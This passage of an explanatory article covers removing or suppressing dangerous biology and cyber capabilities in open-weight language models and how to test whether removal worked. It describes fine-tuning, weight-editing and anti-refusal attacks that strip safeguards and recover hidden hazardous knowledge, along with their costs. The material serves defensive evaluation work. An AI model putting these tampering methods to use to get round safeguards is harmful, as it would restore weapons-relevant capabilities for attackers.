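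O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers, once with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and once with obvious ones, and mixed the results into the second batch of training text. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, even though false statements can't teach true facts. The researchers think the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions. If so, a modest rise in score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has recovered old knowledge or even gained new knowledge.

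Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from the training data, then trained the models to refuse, and found that these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method, and that this knowledge comes from a small share of documents. A model needs no such knowledge to be rude or willing to help a criminal, so it can learn these tendencies from almost any part of the training data. They call this speculation, but it would explain why filtering worked in one case and not in the others.

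### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

With filtering, a developer has to decide before training whether to keep each document, and can't use the ones it removes. With gradient routing, which Alex Cloud, Alexander Turner and others introduced in 2024, the model trains on every document, but the developer controls which weights each document can update.

The developer sets aside a block of weights for the dangerous subject. For each document, training then takes the step

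θ_new = θ_old − η m ⊙ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the ordinary pretraining loss, η is the step size, and m is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the gradient gets multiplied by the matching entry of m. For a dangerous document, m can be 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all the others, so that only the reserved weights learn from it. Selective gradient masking, a later variant from researchers at Anthropic, follows this strict rule. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

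Gradient routing is attractive mainly because it can limit the effect of wrong labels. If a filter misses a dangerous document, every weight in the model can learn from it. Under gradient routing, a missed document also changes the shared weights, but by then the reserved weights may already predict much of what it contains. As with gradient ascent, the push is proportional to 1 − p. If the reserved weights have raised a token's probability p from 10% to 90%, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which makes the shared weights much less likely to learn the same thing.

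This reasoning assumes that the reserved weights respond to the missed document. They may not if the document differs a lot from the labelled ones, and a classifier is most likely to miss documents that differ in this way.

Deleting weights reduces the model's capacity and harms any harmless skills that have come to rely on the reserved block. A developer can limit this damage by briefly training the remaining weights on harmless text after the deletion. Unlike filtering, this method produces two models from one training run, so a company could keep the complete one for approved users and release the other.

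### Copying a model into a fresh network

Gradient routing has to start before the model has learned anything. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability afterwards might instead use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee and colleagues, led by Cloud and Turner, found that the result depends on the student's initial weights.

Two experiments used small models whose training the researchers controlled. In the first, a model with 100 million weights read a billion tokens each of English and Korean, while a comparison model read only the English. In the second, one model with 300 million weights learned all four arithmetic operations, while another learned only addition and subtraction. Korean stood in for the dangerous capability in the first experiment, and multiplication and division did in the second.

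Each never-taught model then served as the teacher for two students. One student started as the model that had the forbidden skill, and the other started with random weights. Both trained to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to next token y, q(y) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only when the two agree exactly. It fell almost to zero for both students, on forbidden text as well as on permitted text.

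The researchers then fine-tuned the students and the teacher on the forbidden skill for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the most successful at each point. The student that once had the skill relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher.

The formula suggests why. The divergence depends only on outputs, so once the student's outputs match the teacher's, its gradient is zero and training stops changing the weights. Whatever the first student used to process Korean can stay in place as long as it doesn't affect the output. The second student never had those mechanisms, and matching a teacher without Korean didn't require it to learn any.

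A developer who already had a model that had never been taught the capability could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used a model suppressed with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt as the teacher instead, and distilled it into a fresh network of the same design. In every case the student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and some students were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data. The method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the student can copy the teacher on unlabelled text.

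The student can only be as good as its teacher. RMU suppressed the forbidden arithmetic less well than MaxEnt and did more damage to other abilities, and the student distilled from it was also less robust. Distillation can probably also turn a reversible drop in utility into a lasting one. If suppression has hidden some harmless knowledge from the teacher's outputs, the student won't learn it, and brief retraining will no longer bring it back.

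### Damaging a model and repairing it

Training a fresh network costs about as much as building the model again. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the student is a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its random counterpart is −0.20. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the new weight is

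0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188

When α is 0, the student is the suppressed model itself, and when both numbers are 1, it is a fresh network. The undamaged suppressed model then acts as the teacher until the student regains at least 95% of its performance on permitted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

To compare settings, the researchers placed each student on a scale between the suppressed model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data:

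robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Each P is a model's performance on the forbidden task after the same attack. If fine-tuning brings the suppressed model to 80% on multiplication, the filtered one to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75.

More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues counted compute in training steps, which leaves out running the teacher. A teacher of the same size would add roughly a third to the compute for each step, so the real saving may be smaller.

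This comparison is with retraining an existing model. A developer who knows before pretraining which subject to exclude can filter the training data for about 1% extra cost, and for a leading system, even 60% of the cost of retraining is a very large sum. UNDO makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil the model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because suppressing the capability first would add little to the cost. However, the students in these experiments were the same size as their teachers, so it is not yet known how well the method works with smaller students.

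The results were less impressive on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and attacked it in seven ways with WMDP-related text. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning on biology and computer security. But MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between general performance and resistance, so UNDO no longer had the advantage it had shown on Korean and arithmetic.

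Too little repair is the likely reason. These are the MMLU scores after distillation for different amounts of damage, with β at 0:

| α | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

At 0.6, the setting used in the small experiments, Gemma's answers were no better than guesses. The researchers had trained it on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original 2 trillion. The small models had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover from the same damage. For Gemma, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times the amount used.

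So Gemma's utility drop mostly measures how much repair remained. Shrinking the weights would have lowered MMLU in the same way even if the model had contained nothing dangerous, and a model at the bottom of the table isn't necessarily safer than one whose developer could afford to finish the repair. Lee and colleagues expect large companies to do better because they have the original data and far more compute. That is plausible, but the small experiments don't settle it, and full-scale ones would be expensive.

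### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, shows what leaving out data can achieve when the target is a skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts from the company's launch post that Moonshot noticed its models getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up their later training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

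Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. In its internal test, a model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must write an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice. Within three attempts, the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%.

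Developers rarely publish a comparison like this, and the effect looks modest. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solves four tasks in five. On a test with 100 tasks, a gap of 9.5 points would be about the size of the 95% margin of error. Allowing more attempts would probably narrow the gap too. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the models would score 54% and 43% with one attempt, and both would score above 99% with ten. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores would converge more slowly than this.

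Three things could explain the remaining 81%. The filters may have missed a lot of security material. K3.1 Pro also builds on an earlier model, Kimi K3, and Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned in pretraining was still there. Or the skill may hardly need security data, because a model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it. A better filter at the same stages would solve only the first problem.

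The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning, which matters more now that the model is public. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the weights have been on Hugging Face since 4 November 2026, under a licence that allows modification and fine-tuning. A recovery test would fine-tune both versions on the same security tasks and compare how fast they improve. If the released version caught up almost at once, Moonshot would have suppressed the last 9.5 points rather than removed them. Running this test on a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes a lot of hardware, and outsiders have only the released version.

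Moonshot's stated goal was narrower than removal. The Indian Express quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard compares the model with models people can already use, so a model could meet it and still be very good at hacking. The standard also loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

### Mistakes in the filter

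Even a filter that catches 99% of 50,000 documents on a dangerous subject would leave 500 in the training data. That may be too few for a model with 7 billion weights to learn much from, but larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the same filter may not be good enough for the next model. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model and want to see how the results change with scale.

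Their test also favored the filter, because the keywords came from the WMDP forget set and the questions came from the WMDP benchmark. The filter therefore targeted almost exactly what the researchers measured. They acknowledge that they used the benchmark as their target and did not try to define which biology is too dangerous to teach. A developer has to define this, and the filter would miss material about a threat that nobody thought of when compiling the keywords.

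A more aggressive filter misses fewer harmful documents but removes more harmless ones. Removing 8.4% of documents, as the strong filter does, seems acceptable for biology, at least judging by general benchmarks. A developer who also filtered chemistry, computer security and nuclear physics this way would lose more, though less than the sum of the four losses, because some documents would fall under more than one subject. Adding circuit breaking to a filter is one way to avoid such extreme filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the combination resisted worked examples in the prompt and attacks on the activations better than filtering alone.

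### What defenders lose

Removal can also create the blind spots that Barez and colleagues warned about. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review, but the data it removed might have made K3.1 Pro better at that work.

A filtered model can still use sensitive information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could make use of this weakness by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and giving the model access only when it is working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get nearly the full model, while an anonymous user would get only the filtered one. The company would face the difficult but familiar problems of protecting the database and deciding whom to trust.

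A database can supply facts, such as the details of a known software flaw, but it can't easily replace the practice that makes a model good at finding new flaws. To serve users who need that skill, a company would need a second model trained on the security data, such as the complete version from gradient routing.

Neither arrangement works for open weights, because the developer can't control who supplies the missing material or who downloads the second model. The developer has to choose one level of capability for both defenders and attackers, and Moonshot chose a level that is still high.

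## What a careful evaluation of capability suppression includes

A safeguard can lower a model's hazard score to near chance, greatly reduce its general performance and withstand an attack without removing any capability. To find out what the safeguard did, a developer has to compare the safeguarded model with other models and attack them all in the same way.

Alder is an invented open-weight model whose developer has tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous virology. Three results look encouraging. Alder's score on a four-option hazard test has fallen from 65% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a four-option general test has fallen from 68% to 54%, which the developer takes as a sign that the training made deep changes to the model. Fine-tuning Alder on virology papers for 100 steps raised the hazard score only to 31%.

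### The claim and the attacker

The developer should write down its claim before testing begins. Otherwise, it can present a failed removal as a successful suppression after seeing the results. The claim also determines what evidence is needed. Testers can check a claim that the model refuses with prompts alone. A claim that the capability is suppressed needs a stated limit, for example that no attack costing less than $1,000 brings it back. To claim that the capability has been removed, the developer needs to compare the model with one that was never taught it, or with a good substitute for such a model.

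The developer also has to state what access, skill, money and data it assumes the attacker has. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the attack to well-resourced groups. They add, however, that one such group can share its altered copy with everyone else. The evaluation should therefore assume the most capable attacker who is likely to try.

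Testers also have to measure utility again after every attack. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines a defence as successful if the attacked model either does not comply with harmful requests or has lost its general capability.

Alder's developer claims to have removed the capability. It assumes that a small team has the model's weights, $10,000 for computing and a collection of virology papers. It will count the capability as restored if the hazard score reaches 45%, halfway between guessing and the original score, while the general score stays within 10 points of the original 68%.

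### Comparison models

The original model shows how much knowledge there was to lose. A model that was never taught the knowledge shows how a model behaves without it and how long it takes to learn it. Alder's developer has such a model, trained on filtered data.

Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that the never-taught reference model lacks the capability, though. Scale AI describes a study of Evo 2, an open-weight biology model whose developers had filtered out data from dangerous pathogens. The researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques could recover it. The reference model therefore needs the same recovery tests as the safeguarded one.

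Developers also need a third model, an equal-damage control. They make it by damaging the original model in a way unrelated to the hazard until its utility matches the safeguarded model's. They could add random noise to the weights, or repeat the safeguard's training with harmless text in place of the forget set. Any damaged model will do worse on a hazard test, and an attack that involves training may repair some of the damage. Without the control, a tester can't tell how much of the lower hazard score comes from general damage.

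Random noise may not damage a model the way a safeguard does, so a careful evaluation includes two or three controls made by different methods. If their hazard scores differ by 10 points, the estimate of general damage is uncertain by at least that much.

### Utility, near the hazard and far from it

The developer has to separate format errors from lost knowledge before making the control. Alder's 54% on the general test came from a program that looks for an answer letter. When a grader reads the whole answer, the score is 60%, so 6 of the 14 lost points were due to formatting. A control damaged until it really scored 54% would be weaker than Alder, and general damage would seem to explain more of the fall on the hazard test than it does.

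Utility tests should include both legitimate tasks in subjects close to the hazard, such as introductory virology, and harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts with a harmless one. A model that refuses everything therefore scores well on safety but very badly on over-refusal.

Refusals and knowledge need separate tests because one can change without the other. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports results on Llama 3.1 8B for TAR and for SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Refusals of ordinary instructions rose about equally, from 0.1% to 2.4% with TAR and 2.6% with SEAM. But MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 47.4% with TAR and only to 63.0% with SEAM.

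These are the scores for Alder and its comparison models before any attack:

| Model | Hazard test (%) | General test (%) | Introductory virology (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 68 | 72 | 1 |
| Safeguarded | 28 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| Equal-damage control | 57 | 60 | 63 | 1 |
| Never-taught | 27 | 67 | 70 | 1 |

General damage alone lowered the control's hazard score by 8 points. The safeguard lowered it by 37, so it also affected virology specifically. These scores don't show whether the safeguard removed or hid the capability behind the other 29 points.

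The model that was never taught dangerous virology does as poorly on it as the safeguarded model, but much better on introductory virology (70% against 49%). Removing the dangerous knowledge therefore did not require losing the harmless virology. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing a model's utility after unlearning with that of a reference model. Unlearning should not suppress any ability the reference model has.

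### Recovery tests at several budgets

The developer's own attack on Alder used 100 training steps with default settings, which were poorly tuned, and produced a hazard score of 31%. When testers try 40 combinations of settings and choose the best on a separate set of questions, 100 steps raise the score to 45%, which meets the developer's threshold.

Testers should try several attack budgets, because a defence may withstand a short attack and fail under a longer one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent tests find that the best methods withstand several hundred training steps. These figures are hard to compare because one step can include dozens of examples. Testers should report steps, examples,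 compute and the attacker's working time.

A careful evaluation includes methods that need little compute as well as fine-tuning. In the tests of TAR and SEAM, editing the model without training it produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did. Such an edit also can't teach a model hundreds of facts, so when one raises Alder's hazard score from 28% to 41%, that is strong evidence that much of the knowledge is still in the model.

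The testers then run the split test on all the models, training them on half of the hazardous facts. The safeguarded model's score on the untrained half rises from 28% to 55%. The never-taught model's score rises only from 27% to 29%, so training on one half taught it almost nothing about the other. The control scores 57%.

Of the 37 points Alder lost on the hazard test, training on other facts brought back 27, which the safeguard had hidden. Another 8 points were lost to general damage that also affected the control. The safeguard might have removed the remaining 2 points, but with 400 questions in the untrained half, the margin of error on a score of 55% is about 5 points.

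Without the control, the testers would have seen the score recover to 55% instead of 65% and might have concluded that the safeguard had removed a quarter of the knowledge. The same test on harmless virology raised the safeguarded model's score from 49% to 62%, nearly the control's 63%, so the safeguard had hidden that knowledge too.

### Curves of recovery against cost

The remaining test of the removal claim is to train the models on the whole collection of virology papers and record the hazard score at each budget. These are the median scores from five runs, each with the training examples in a different random order:

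| Training steps | Safeguarded (%) | Equal-damage control (%) | Never-taught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 57 | 27 |
| 10 | 33 | 57 | 27 |
| 100 | 45 | 57 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 58 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 64 | 45 |

The safeguarded model reaches 45% after 100 steps, while the never-taught model takes 10,000. The recovery ratio is therefore 100/10,000, or 0.01, so the claim that the capability was removed has failed. The attacked model also scores 61% on the general test after 100 steps, so it is still useful to the attacker.

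The spread across individual runs shows how precise the ratio is. Suppose the safeguarded model took 60 to 190 steps to reach the threshold, and the never-taught model took 7,000 to 16,000. The ratio could then be anywhere from 60/16,000 to 190/7,000, or about 0.004 to 0.03, which is far below 1 throughout. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so the developer should report the fastest recovery as well as the median.

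Costs in dollars are easier to compare with the attacker's budget. If each step costs 2 cents, restoring the capability costs $2 for someone who knows the right settings. Finding them with 40 runs of 1,000 steps would cost $800, but only the first attacker would pay this if the settings become public. Teaching the capability to the model that never learned it costs $200. All of these costs are well within the assumed budget of $10,000, so even complete removal would not have stopped this attacker, who already has the papers.

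These prices are invented but plausible. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers. Alder's developer can truthfully say that the safeguard hides dangerous virology from ordinary users. The developer should also report how much it costs to undo the safeguard and how the safeguard affects Alder's performance on harmless virology.

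### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

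The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and general performance on benchmarks such as GPQA held up. They then used the same method to train the model further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking competitions with a computer terminal.

The biology results show why an evaluation needs to separate refusal from inability. The released model scored 0 on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human expert baseline. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points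 better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

Training on hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level competition problems. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code, but the number would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

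OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The attack was far stronger than most in the research literature, and the researchers compared gpt-oss with models people could already use. They did not give the other open-weight models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Erring in that direction is reasonable when deciding whether a release is safe.

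However, the study measured how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss, not whether a safeguard had removed anything. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. To check the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The two did about equally well on biology after anti-refusal training, so the reduction had no substantial effect. The researchers did not train gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, though they say doing so might have made it more capable.

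Comparisons with existing models can also miss risk that builds up over time. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Developers without OpenAI's resources can use free software from the research organisation FAR.AI. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

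effective capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of harmful requests answered

The safety gap is how much this number rises when testers remove the safeguards. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that answers 5% of harmful requests scores 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests it answers to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the model scores 0.72 and the gap is 0.68. Refusals don't lower the accuracy figure, because the software compares the probabilities of the answer letters, as Łucki and colleagues did.

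The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, but models without safeguards answered up to 95%. The gap in effective capability between the two versions therefore grew with model size, and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. For most of the Llama models, effective capability with safeguards stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would have missed the growing risk.

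The formula gives too much credit for guessing, since a model with no relevant knowledge scores 0.25 if it answers every request. Counting only points above chance, the largest Llama model scores about twice as high as the smallest (60 points against 30), while the raw scores differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

The formula also leaves out answer quality. Fine-tuning typically lowered ratings of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10–30 points, although multiple-choice accuracy stayed steady. Editing out the refusals without training caused no such loss. Larger models lost less quality from fine-tuning, which is another reason to think the gap grows faster than the formula suggests.

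The safeguards in these models mainly made them refuse, so the gap measures how much dangerous capability remains behind the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models designed to resist tampering. To evaluate a claim that a capability has been removed, a developer would have to add a model that was never taught the capability and a control model with an equal loss of general performance.

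### Tests for deleted training data

Yoon and colleagues designed their tests for developers who claim to have removed the influence of particular training data. They ask for:

- a reference model, with an account of how the developer made it and what it stands in for;
- measures of how far the unlearned model's behaviour is from the reference;
- new tasks that use the same skill as the deleted data but none of its questions;
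- recovery tests on both the unlearned model and the reference.

The new tasks are easy to confuse with utility tests. In the earlier example of a company that used another company's mathematics solutions without permission, the developer would test the model on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problem. If the model does better than the reference, the deleted data still influences it. If it does worse, the developer has suppressed something the model would have learned anyway.

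These tests set a stricter standard for the reference model than OpenAI's do, but they provide little information about how much an attacker would have to spend to recover the capability. For a claim about weapons knowledge, where nobody can list all the relevant documents, it matters more how much capability an attacker can recover at each level of spending than whether the model behaves exactly like the reference model.

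### What developers publish

Few developers report testing what happens when someone tampers with their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for popular language models from ten organisations, all released between January and October 2025. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported a tampering test, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. To the researchers' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from fine-tuning attacks run before its release. The researchers caution that developers may have done work they didn't report.

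At least one developer has since reported such a test. Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The model has about a trillion weights, and a smaller version with 276 billion followed later that month. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company found that the fine-tuned versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offer.

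This is useful evidence about refusals, but less informative than OpenAI's study. The post gives no scores, and it describes training the models to comply rather than to get better at biology or hacking. It also compares them with models already available, so the warning about a series of small steps applies here too.

Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among the models whose documentation mentioned no tampering tests. Z.ai has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for developers to act at lower levels of measured capability if they plan to release the weights, because they can't add controls after release.

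### Cost, missing references and closed models

Testing every kind of attack with every setting would take too many resources, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. But a developer can start with the tests that need the fewest resources and stop as soon as one disproves the claim. The edit to Alder needed few resources, and its result already showed that complete removal was very unlikely. Developers need the more demanding tests only for safeguards that pass the earlier ones, and only if they want to make a strong claim about those safeguards.

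For a large company, the expense is also modest compared with the cost of the model. If a leading system costs $200 million to build, a $2 million evaluation adds 1%. Small developers and outside researchers have a harder time affording one. They can still test smaller models from the same family, but the safety gap grows with model size, so the results may understate the risk.

For the largest systems, a never-taught model would cost about as much as the system itself. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often out of reach, and say the developer should then state and justify a substitute or make a more modest claim. The substitute might be a smaller pair of models, one trained with the dangerous material and one without, or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that material. A saved copy works well if the dangerous data came late in training. If the data was scattered throughout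 pretraining, an early copy will also lack much harmless knowledge.

Small reference models tend to need more examples than large ones to learn a subject, so they may overstate how many a large model would need. The recovery ratio would then be too low, making the safeguard look worse than it is. Training reference models of several sizes would show how quickly the number of examples changes with size. Developers can also test on independent facts, which can reveal hidden knowledge without a reference model that was never taught the subject.

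Closed models need less testing because the developer can still respond to misuse. A company that claims only that its system refuses dangerous requests can concentrate on prompt attacks, refusals of harmless requests and how quickly it notices a successful attack. Some tampering tests are still worthwhile because they can give early warning of which suppressed capabilities new prompts might recover. These tests matter more if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. Thinking Machines says fine-tuning access carries more potential for misuse than ordinary access, but less than releasing the weights. A company that might later release the weights should run the full evaluation first.
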